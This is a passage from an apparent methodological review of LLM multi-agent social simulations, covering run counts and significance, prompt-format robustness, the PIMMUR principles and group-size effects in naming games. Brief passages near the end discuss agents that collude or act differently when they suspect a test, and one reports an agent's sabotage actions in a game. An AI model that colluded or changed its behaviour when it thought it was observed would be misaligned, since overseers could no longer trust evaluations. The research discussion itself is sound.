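Interaction had a clearer effect on agents' opinions about the topic they discussed. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents discuss topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds, and compared each group with the same agents writing alone. The solo agents lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions, nearly all of it in the first step. Groups lost 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whom, and ended less diverse than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. Without the solo runs,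 the researchers would have attributed the whole loss to discussion.

The 108 comparisons are not fully independent either. They share just 36 solo runs, each of which is the control for three groups. They also share just three random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), and runs with the same seed begin with the same assigned opinions. Fadel and colleagues therefore treat their tests as evidence of consistency across the conditions they tried, and warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

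### What a handful of runs can establish

Zheng and colleagues compared conditions with an exact permutation test, which works well for small experiments because it doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. The researcher takes one number from each run and lists every way of dividing these numbers into two groups of the original sizes. The p-value is the fraction of these divisions that give a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one.

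With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the two conditions. Even if all three runs in one condition score higher than all three in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, because swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. With eight runs against five, there are 1,287 possible divisions. In Greenfield, the actual difference was 0.917 and no other division gave one as large, so the p-value was 1/1,287.

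| Runs in the two conditions | Possible divisions | Lowest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 0.0008 |

The unit of analysis can greatly change how strong the evidence appears. In one follow-up experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced the agents' structured memory with excerpts from past conversations and did three runs with conversation and three without. In Greenfield, a test that counted each agent as an observation gave a p-value of about 0.00000006, while the exact test on runs gave 0.10, the lowest value it could give with three runs per condition. A t-test on the six run averages would give about 0.04, but it assumes that the averages follow a bell curve. There are too few runs to check this assumption, so the best solution is to do more.

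Testing more outcomes increases the number of independent runs needed. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares ways of governing an agent population, with five runs for each. On measures such as autonomy and fairness, every run under one system scored higher than every run under another, which gives a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible with five runs per system. But there were 15 comparisons, and the standard Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises the p-value to 0.12, so no difference could have been significant after correction with only five runs per system. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons in advance, which reduces the correction.

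As a rough rule, each condition needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs to give about an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. Going by the spread in Zheng and colleagues' data, confirming a difference of 0.230 between talking and solo writing in Greenfield would take about 18 runs of each. Riverton would need more than 40. Their result is therefore too imprecise to rule out a modest social effect.

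### Results on other models

Zheng and colleagues first compared briefs plus conversation with briefs alone on five more models, using three runs per condition. Averaged over the two scenarios, the difference was positive for all five, ranging from 0.094 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.125 for Qwen3-VL-32B. If the true effect were zero, all five differences would be positive about 3% of the time. No single model's result could reach significance on its own.

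A second set of five, which shares two models with the first, had eight runs with conversation and five without:

| Model | Difference in Greenfield | p-value | Difference in Riverton | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.645 | 0.0008 | 1.289 | 0.0008 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 0.631 | 0.0008 | 0.836 | 0.0008 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.533 | 0.11 | 1.125 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.112 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
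| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.108 | 0.81 | 0.295 | 0.48 |

The effect is therefore fairly common but far from universal. GPT-4.1-mini barely changed. The GLM-4.7-Flash results are uninformative because its questionnaire answers were close to random even without interaction. These tests also had no solo condition, so they can't show whether the changes in the other models required a partner.

### Five seeds in the Energy Society

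In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) placed five agents, each run on a different small language model, in an economy where generating text uses up energy. Larger models use more. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions and can give it to each other. An agent that runs out is inactive until another agent donates some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's, and did five runs of up to 30 rounds in each setting, using the same five seeds for each setting.

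Some of the results are convincing despite the small number of runs. In the standard version, agents with the selfish goal did not donate in any of the five runs. With the shared goal, the two largest models alone received 59 donations.

Other results are much less certain. With the shared goal, both of these larger models stayed active for 5.2 rounds longer on average:

| Model | Active rounds, selfish goal | Active rounds, shared goal | Standard error of the difference |
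|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 ± 9.5 | 19.2 ± 2.6 | about 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 10.4 ± 1.7 | about 1.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference is about five times its standard error. For Qwen3-8B, the difference could easily be due to chance, because the selfish runs varied so much. Confirming that difference would take about 29 runs per setting, by the planning rule above.

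Using the same seeds in every setting is a good idea because it gives the agents the same sequence of available jobs and removes one source of variation. The natural test then compares the two runs that share each seed. However, five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so an exact paired test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. A sixth seed would lower this limit to 0.031.

Hansen and colleagues report how often agents did something by pooling the actions from all five runs, which hides the variation between runs. In a version that allowed sabotage, for instance, one agent used it for 8% of its actions. That is four acts, and readers can't tell from the pooled figure whether they came from one run or several. Agents with the shared goal also chose a larger share of hard questions in five of the six versions of the economy, but six coin tosses give a split at least that uneven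 22% of the time. The six versions also use the same seeds, so their results may not be independent. Hansen and colleagues advise caution about small differences because of the limited number of runs.

More runs would not fix a comparison in which two things change at once. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion phase, the number of collisions, where agents chose the same job, rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run with the selfish goal. They conclude that discussion helps agents coordinate. But without discussion the agents also used less energy and stayed active longer, so there were more of them to collide. In another version, where discussion continued but no agent ran out of energy, there were 19.2 collisions per run. Most of the increase may therefore come from having more active agents.

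### What to report

Readers can't judge these results without knowing how many runs produced them. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting standard for simulations with LLM agents, calls for researchers to report this number and, separately, the unit over which they calculated variation. A margin of error calculated across 1,000 posts in one run doesn't show how much results vary between runs, as one calculated across 30 runs does. The standard also distinguishes studies that report only one run from studies that don't report the number.

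Researchers should list their seeds and explain what each controls. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, a seed fixed the random choices of the town's program but not the model's answers, so reusing a seed didn't reproduce the run. Five runs under one set of rules produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. The average of 52 is not close to any of them, so it is better to publish every run's result, as Zheng and colleagues did for their main comparison. Because runs can vary this much, readers should also be cautious about Emergence World, which had only one run for each model.

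*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses a more thorough design. It compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, identical except for their seeds, with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum Voat. This gives a measure of how much results vary among the runs and among the Voat periods, so the difference between the two averages can be judged against that variation.

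The exact model version matters because providers change the models behind their services. In Zheng and colleagues' first set of additional models, the DeepSeek runs with conversation listed the model as "deepseek-chat", while those without conversation listed "deepseek-v4-flash". Any difference in results could therefore come from the conversation or from the model. Recording the version and date of every run makes such problems visible, and alternating runs between conditions keeps a model change from affecting only one condition.

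Finally, a study that attributes a change to interaction needs control runs in which the agents don't interact. Each agent in these runs should take the same number of steps, have the same kind of memory and, if possible, read and write the same amount of text as in the main runs. Leaving the agents idle is not enough, because solo writing produced most of the shift in the clone experiment. Even with proper controls, 30 runs with one prompt can't show whether different wording would have changed the result.

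## Whether results survive changes in wording and setup

A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the experiment, and realistic if it matches what people do. Researchers who simulate people need both properties, and a result can have one without the other. Agents that cooperate in every round under every prompt produce a robust result, but an unrealistic one, because people sometimes defect. A simulation whose average matches a human experiment may stop matching when someone rewords the prompt.

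A robustness audit is a planned set of reruns that checks whether a result survives changes to the setup. Some reruns change the design of the simulated situation, such as who meets whom or how much agents remember. Others change only how the same situation is presented, for example by putting an agent's instructions in a table instead of a sentence. A result that depends on the design may reveal something about that design. Dependence on presentation is more worrying, because theories of cooperation or polarisation give no reason for formatting to matter.

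### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0. Each agent's persona, a short description of its character and aims, told it to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent and adjust its strategy to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote this persona in three formats (plain prose, bullet points and a table) and did 30 runs with each. Among GPT-5.2 agents, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with bullet points than with prose. Among DeepSeek V3.2 agents, the difference between those two formats was about 1 percentage point.

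Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reported fuller results five months later. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with prose and 23.0% with bullet points. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, for all four models:

| Model | From prose to bullet points | From prose to a table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
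| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The wording of the three versions differs slightly. The bullet points end with a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, which is less prominent in the prose. This could have encouraged defection, but the table contains the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 agents given the table cooperated about 97% of the time. The layout itself therefore seems to matter for GPT-5.2. For Gemini, the bullet points and the table had nearly the same effect, so the small change in wording may be the cause.

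The researchers also had single agents play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the agent's last move. Switching GPT-5.2's prompt from prose to bullet points changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points in pairs of agents. Switching from prose to a table changed it by an average of 59 points against the programs but only 1 point in pairs. Testing how sensitive one agent is to its prompt therefore doesn't show how sensitive a group will be.

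Some of this difference may come from the prompts rather than the opponents. In the May results, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with prose against the program that always cooperates. This is the largest gap possible, so the agents with the table must have defected in every round, including the first. Yet agents with the same persona almost always cooperated when paired with each other. An agent has no record of its opponent in the first round, so something else in the prompt probably differed between the two situations.

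The results for game instructions are odd in a similar way. Describing the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player raised cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents with the prose persona by 19.3 points compared with the standard wording. They therefore can't have cooperated more than 80.7% of the time with the standard wording, but agents with the same persona cooperated 98.2% of the time in the comparison of personas. Some other difference between the two comparisons must have changed cooperation by at least 17 points, which tends to support the researchers' argument.

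### When the setup is part of the finding

In their second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network on which 100 agents discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion and saw recent posts from its direct neighbours, which it could repost or reply to. The researchers measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion. One of their measures, stance assortativity, is 0 if agents mix at random and 1 if they interact only with agents who agree with them.

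With GPT-5.2, linking like-minded agents slightly more often at the start raised the final assortativity from 0.142 to 0.247, and a further increase raised it to 0.287. The share of interactions within the same side rose from 46% to about 54%. Theories of echo chambers predict that this change in design should matter. The result limits the claim to networks where like-minded people are already somewhat clustered, but it doesn't make the simulation unreliable.

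In the October experiments, rewriting the agents' profiles from bullet points into prose lowered assortativity by 0.194 for GPT-5.2, more than the difference between the least and most clustered networks in the May study. The same change had practically no effect for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some smaller effects differed between the two papers. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the larger feed changed assortativity by only 0.001, while more frequent activity raised it by 0.068. Both experiments used GPT-5.2, 30 runs per condition and the same published settings. The May paper did not correct for multiple comparisons, so its feed effect may have been a false positive.

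### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues argue that studies making stronger claims should be audited more thoroughly. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should at least show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. If researchers claim to have found the mechanism behind polarisation, they should also vary the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and the network. Claims about policy need the most testing, because readers may take a simulated effect as a prediction about the real world. The audit should also be more thorough when the simulation is open-ended or the subject is high-stakes, such as public health.

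Their checklist, called TRAILS, covers eight aspects of design and five of presentation. Researchers state their claim, choose which aspects to vary and, before looking at the results, decide how much change the claim can tolerate. They then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. By these standards, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents reliably cooperate is sensitive to implementation, and the claim that they form echo chambers is limited in scope. Finding no significant effect from a change doesn't prove robustness, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

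The verdict depends on which changes researchers judge relevant to the social process, and those judgements can be debatable. Ye and colleagues treat how often agents are active as irrelevant, although how often people post seems quite relevant to a real social network. The scheme makes researchers state such judgements openly, but it can't settle them. Ye and colleagues accept that no study can vary everything, and ask researchers to list what they left untested.

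### A benchmark with human baselines

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested both robustness and realism. Its benchmark, SILICA, puts twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, through five kinds of game with published human results. Changes to the design had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons (50%), compared with 8 of 71 (11%) for changes to the presentation.

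A few changes in presentation had very large effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B. Groups of Phi-3 agents formed a naming convention in 90% of runs when their persona was written as a sentence and in no runs when it was written as a table. A design change that many researchers would consider a technical detail, asking agents to reason step by step before answering, lowered cooperation by 99 points in Qwen3-8B.

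Bin Tareaf's overall results are still much less alarming than those of Ye and colleagues. This could be partly because Bin Tareaf counts the framing of the game as design, while Ye and colleagues count it as presentation. But this explains little. In the October results for pairs of agents, cooperation changes significantly in 21 of 48 comparisons of presentation, and in 15 of 36 when framing is left out, so the share stays above 40%.

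The ability to detect small effects probably matters more. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs on each side of a comparison and corrected for three or six comparisons at a time. Bin Tareaf used only ten runs for each changed version and corrected for many more comparisons. The 1.3-point change in DeepSeek was significant in the first study but would almost certainly not have been detected in the second. Significant changes of more than ten points appear in 7 of the 36 October comparisons (19%), all involving the persona.

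The two studies also used different personas. Bin Tareaf's standard persona was neutral, while the one used by Ye and colleagues told agents to look for ways to exploit their opponent. Format may matter more when it affects how strongly a model follows an instruction that conflicts with its usual behaviour. The studies also had no models in common. Researchers therefore should not treat 11% as a general rate of fragility and need to test their own model with their own prompt.

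To test realism, Bin Tareaf compared the agents with averages or ranges from human experiments. In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a common pool, and every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player. People contribute about half of their points at first and around 15% by the end. A model counted as matching people only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within a margin chosen in advance, which was 10 percentage points for this game. This is stricter than checking that the difference isn't statistically significant, because a model could pass that check just because the study was small and noisy.

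Eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Only one showed the human decline in contributions, while seven contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple rule-based agent, which contributes when others do, reproduced the decline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people typically cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time, and no model fell within that range.

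Several of these baselines rest on a single experiment, and most participants were university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that misses the average may still resemble people somewhere else. However, the difference in how contributions change over time is harder to dismiss, because contributions have declined in many human experiments.

An audit can also miss an important detail that nobody thought to vary. In SILICA's naming game, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with the first name on the list. Six models reached a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest the program could detect one, which at first looked like coordination without negotiation. When each agent received its own random order and unreadable answers were replaced with a random name, most of these models needed 75 to 129 interactions.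 They still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself and not just for its position. The original audit had no test for these effects, and Bin Tareaf added one only after reading the transcripts.

### The six PIMMUR principles

A result's stability can't show whether it comes from the agents or from the experimenter. *The PIMMUR Principles*, in its September 2026 version, sets six requirements for simulations used to support claims about human society and checks 576 studies from 350 papers against them. Each percentage excludes studies that gave too little information.

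| Principle | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to a summary the researcher wrote | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one step to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
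| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from people | 36.1% |

In all, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4%) clearly met all six. A study can break a principle that has little to do with its claim, so breaking one doesn't necessarily make its findings wrong. Some principles are easy to meet. Profile, for example, requires only one personal attribute per agent, such as an occupation.

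To test Unawareness, the researchers gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its purpose and expected result. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They recognised strategic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma about 84% of the time, but open-ended societies only about 25%. In a pilot, older models were right in 50.8% of cases, and the researchers take the increase as a sign that more capable models make worse stand-ins for people. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

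The figures for Minimal-Control are less certain. On average, the six models flagged 50.6% of prompts as steering the agents, but they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 28.0% of studies, while Gemini-3.7-Flash accepted 73.1%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often treated ordinary personality descriptions as steering, but the human judges did not.

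### Does recognising the experiment change behaviour?

As in the data-leakage dispute, a model may be able to name an experiment without using that knowledge while playing. Bin Tareaf asked models whether they recognised each game and found that their answers did not predict how they behaved. A better test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer scores well.

One such test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection, though people often reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, a player who rejected received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more points. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up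 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human threshold better than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, and showed no sign of recalling the usual human responses or taking the payoffs into account.

### What happened when researchers reran the studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* reran five studies with changes designed to satisfy its principles. In the most straightforward case, removing the instruction to "demonstrate confirmation bias" from a study of how fake news spreads lowered the share of agents who believed the news from 56.1% to 32.8%. The difference was still 16 points with reworded prompts, so it doesn't depend on one exact phrasing. The original design remains useful for studying a population that someone has deliberately made biased.

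Another study tested the theory that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. When agents were given labels for who was a friend or an enemy, 60.7% of the groups of three ended in a balanced state. This fell to 34.4% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. The agents given labels often cited the theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence that they recognised it. When the researchers made their changes separately, hiding the purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, while adding interaction made almost no difference. But hiding the purpose also meant replacing a question about positive or negative opinions with an open-ended one, so some of the fall could come from the new question rather than the agents' lack of awareness.

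In a version of the telephone game, agents told to be as accurate as possible passed a message along a chain. The message changed faster without this instruction. The researchers also report no statistical difference from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but this is weak evidence that the two behaved alike, because the estimated gap between them was four times as large as the statistically significant gap between the original and uninstructed agents, though much less precise.

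In the fourth study, researchers told a single agent how many others had supposedly chosen each answer to a question. When agents discussed the question instead, they were less likely to follow the majority. This also changed the task, because a discussion contains arguments as well as a count of opinions. In the fifth study, a few agents in a growing network gained far more friends than the rest, and this pattern persisted when the researchers hid how many friends each agent had.

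The reruns therefore show that prompts and experimental procedures can produce a supposedly social result, but not how often this happens. The five studies are not a representative sample of the 576, because the researchers chose studies that had released complete code and broke at least one of the two principles most likely to matter.

### The right total from the wrong individuals

Comparing simulations with human data only on averages can mislead. Suppose 40% of people always cooperate and the rest never do. A simulation in which every agent cooperates 40% of the time would match the overall cooperation rate but misrepresent how every individual behaves.

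Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, looked for this problem by repeating a large human experiment with language models. Players on a network chose between cooperating and defecting with all their neighbours at once. The researchers called the choices "green" and "brown" to make the Prisoner's Dilemma harder to recognise. They tried nine open-weight models and continued with Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to the human level. Some of the agreement between the model's average cooperation and the human average therefore comes from this selection.

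Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. In a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated 36.8% of the time on average and the agents 29.1%. People differed much more from one another than the agents did, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points compared with 6.9. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, people and agents varied by similar amounts. All the agents ran on the same model, so their differences there may reflect their unequal positions.

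As a further check, the researchers simulated players who cooperated at random with the average human probability. On the second network, these players matched the distribution of individual human behaviour better than the language model did. The random players had the advantage of starting with the correct average, but this is still a poor result for the agents.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People generally became more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so, but on the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to. Among players that had just cooperated, the agents' chance of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this difference to 25 points, so random variation can't explain the whole mismatch.

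This matters most for predicting the effect of an intervention. If a few more people start cooperating, their neighbours' reactions determine whether cooperation spreads. A simulation with the right average but the wrong reactions could predict a change in the wrong direction. Wu, Peng and colleagues likewise warn in *Position* that collective agreement doesn't guarantee individual accuracy, and attribute part of the problem to language models' tendency towards mainstream behaviour.

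### Which standards apply to studies of AI systems?

*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that ask how a group of machines behaves, whether or not it resembles a human group. The exemption makes sense for the Profile and Realism principles. A company might deploy 24 copies of one model, so giving them different personalities would make the experiment less relevant. There is also no need to compare them with people.

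The other principles still matter in a different form. An experiment that prompts agents to collude can't show that they collude on their own, so Minimal-Control applies to any claim about spontaneous behaviour. Interaction and Memory should match the system researchers want to understand. If deployed agents see only a summary of what others have done, the experiment should give them the same summary, even though this would be a weakness in a simulation of people.

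Unawareness should be judged by whether agents behave differently because they think they are in a test. Knowledge of social science is not a flaw in itself, since deployed agents have it too. The 65.2% recognition rate doesn't measure this change in behavior, because a model may know that a task resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma and still treat it as real, or suspect a test without knowing which theory it concerns.

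Robustness matters as much for AI systems as for simulations of people, but the changes worth testing are those the system will undergo in use. A newer version of the same model can behave very differently. In SILICA, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and its successor Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. A claim about one deployed system therefore needs tests of that exact model and prompt, and of the edits and updates its operators are likely to make. For such a system, the 75-point effect of bullet points would be a finding in its own right, because someone tidying up the prompt could turn cooperative agents into ones that mostly defect.

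## How the number of agents changes the outcome

Most studies compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size, so they can't show the effect of group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues varied the number of agents playing the two-word naming game and left the rest of the game unchanged. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's announcement of the results for the lead author's university. With some models and word pairs, small and large groups favoured different words.

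### Replacing the model with a table

The largest of these groups were too large to run directly. In one population round, a group of N agents has N encounters, and each encounter takes two model calls. A million agents would need two million calls per round, and the researchers allowed up to 1,000 rounds per run.

They avoided this by listing every memory an agent could have. Each encounter can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each pick one of two words. There is one empty memory, 4 memories of one encounter, 16 of two, and so on up to 1,024 of five, for a total of 1,365. Apart from details such as the shuffled order of the words, the prompt depends only on the agent's memory, so a table of 1,365 probabilities describes nearly everything an agent can do in the game.

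Filling in the table is called policy extraction. The answer format puts the chosen word at a fixed place in the model's reply, where the model computes a score for every possible next piece of text. The researchers kept the scores of the two allowed words and converted them into probabilities that add up to 1. At the randomness setting they used, a word whose score is one point higher than the other's gets a probability of 88%. During a simulation, the program looks up an agent's memory in the table and picks a word at random using the stored probabilities, without calling the model.

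The supplement to the October 2025 preprint describes two checks of this shortcut. For one model (Phi-4) and one word pair, the researchers had the model write 1,000 full answers to each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters. In four of the 64 cases, the share of answers differed from the table at the 5% significance level. About three would do so by chance, and the differences were small. The researchers also ran real groups of different sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations.

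The check on individual memories is stronger than the comparison between real and simulated groups, because the real groups had only 50 runs per size, or 20 for Llama, against 1,000 simulated runs. With 20 runs, the standard error of a proportion near one half is 11 percentage points, so the comparison would miss a moderate difference.

### Amplification, induction and reversal

Interaction can strengthen the agents' initial preference, reverse it, or create a preference where they had none. Flint and colleagues call these effects amplification, reversal and induction.

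Groups of Llama agents choosing between "American" and "Mexican" amplify their members' initial bias. Agents with empty memories lean towards "Mexican", and groups of 24 settle on it more often than expected from this lean alone.

Induction occurs when GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African". The agents start out neutral, but their groups favour "African". The test for neutrality is strict, requiring agents' first choices to be within about one percentage point of an even split.

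Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more agents, so experiments with two to five agents would not have shown it.

The rule-based naming game can also amplify a preference, but Flint and colleagues know of no standard version that produces induction or reversal.

### From near-even odds to near-certainty

The effect of size is easiest to see in the GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African":

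| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (to three figures) |

The same trend appeared with all four models and all eleven word pairs. Above a threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

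Such thresholds depend partly on how many runs the researchers did. If the less favoured word never wins in a thousand runs, its true win rate could still be up to about 0.3%. The threshold is best understood as the population size at which that word wins too rarely for the experiment to detect.

Larger groups are more predictable because luck matters less in them. If ten agents each make their first choice between two words by coin flip, at least seven pick the same word 34% of the time. With 1,000 agents, a split of 70% to 30% or more practically never happens. In a small group, an early imbalance can lead everyone to adopt either word within a few rounds. A large group starts close to the expected split and stays there long enough that the outcome depends on how the agents respond to past encounters.

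This also suggests why reversal needs a minimum group size. The agents' initial preference has the most influence on the first few choices, and in a very small group those choices may decide the outcome.

### The mean-field equation

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation that has no randomness in it. This is called a mean-field analysis, because each agent responds to the average of the whole population instead of to particular partners:

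*dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)*

The letters i, j and k each stand for one of the 1,365 memory states. The share of agents in state k is xₖ, and dxₖ/dt is the rate at which this share changes. One unit of time t is one encounter per agent on average. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The two Σ signs mean that we add up the result over every i and j.

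The term −xₖ removes the agents that were in state k, since each encounter rewrites an agent's memory. The sum adds the agents that enter state k. The product xᵢ xⱼ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is in state i and its partner is in state j.

The values of Pₖ(i, j) come from the table. Suppose an agent in state i picks "African" with a probability of 0.9 and its partner in state j with a probability of 0.3. Both pick it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If they do, the agent moves to the state in which this match is the newest encounter and the oldest encounter has been dropped. The other three outcomes have probabilities of 0.63, 0.03 and 0.07, and each leads to a different state.

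A simplified game with a memory of one encounter shows how the equation produces induction. Suppose agents always repeat a word after a match. After a mismatch, an agent that played "African" plays it again with probability a, and an agent that played "White" switches to "African" with probability b. If p is the share of all choices that are "African", the equation reduces to:

*dp/dt = (a + b − 1) × p(1 − p)*

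If agents always adopt their partner's word after a mismatch, a is 0 and b is 1, so p never changes. This is the endless swapping described earlier in the data-leakage dispute. If a + b is 1.1, p rises from any starting point above zero until everyone uses "African". Starting from an even split, it reaches 99% after about 46 encounters per agent. In an infinitely large group, an average lean of 55% to 45% towards "African" after a mismatch is therefore enough to make the outcome certain, even though the agents have no initial preference.

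### Why some Llama groups never agree

In the full equation, agreement on either word is normally a fixed point, meaning the shares stop changing once the group gets there. If the fixed point is stable, the group returns to agreement after a few agents stray; otherwise, the deviation grows.

For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word is stable or both words are. When both are stable, which word wins depends on the group's starting state. An infinitely large group whose agents all have empty memories always starts in the same state, so the same word always wins.

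Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" cannot sustain agreement on either word. If nearly everyone uses "less", each stray use of "more" leads on average to more than one further use before the agents forget it, so "more" spreads. The same happens with "less" when nearly everyone uses "more". According to the figures in the preprint, small deviations from either word grow by about a fifth per encounter, and the group remains mixed. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable, and agreement on the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable.

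Smaller groups of Llama agents do settle on one of these two words. In a small group, the agents can all happen to use the same word, and once every agent's memory contains only that word, none of them uses the other. In a large group, this would require too many coincidences.

The main findings held when Flint and colleagues changed the rewards, the memory length and the randomness of the models. They also tried a version in which agents gave short written reasons for their choices. Groups in this version also developed a bias that grew with size, though the researchers have not yet established whether reversal occurs. This version was limited to smaller groups because a table can't list every possible conversation.

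The experiments were also limited to two words at a time, groups made up of copies of one model, and networks in which any agent could meet any other. If agents met only their neighbours, separate regions of the network might settle on different words, and the equation cannot represent regions. The researchers chose word pairs already known to provoke bias in language models, so thresholds for other words could be quite different. The bias they measure is the gap between what agents prefer alone and what they settle on together, so it is little guide to whether either choice is good by human standards.

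### Agents that see the whole group

In the naming game, an agent knows only its own encounters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead let each agent see what all the others currently supported. The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's name and opinion ("k" or "z"), and asked which it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

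The choices of nine of the ten models fitted one formula well:

*P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]*

P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, and m is the share of agents supporting that opinion minus the share supporting the other. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of agents support the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent then joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. With β = 3.75, which matches GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, an agent joins the majority 82% of the time, so the majority grows.

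Full agreement among N agents requires β to be above roughly ½ ln N. Even in a unanimous group, each agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about N e^(−2β). This number falls below one only when β exceeds ½ ln N. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, so agreement would become harder in larger groups even if the agents behaved the same way.

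Most models also followed the majority less closely as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement breaks down at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority much more closely than agreement requires. The evidence at that size is limited, since the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree comes from a single run.

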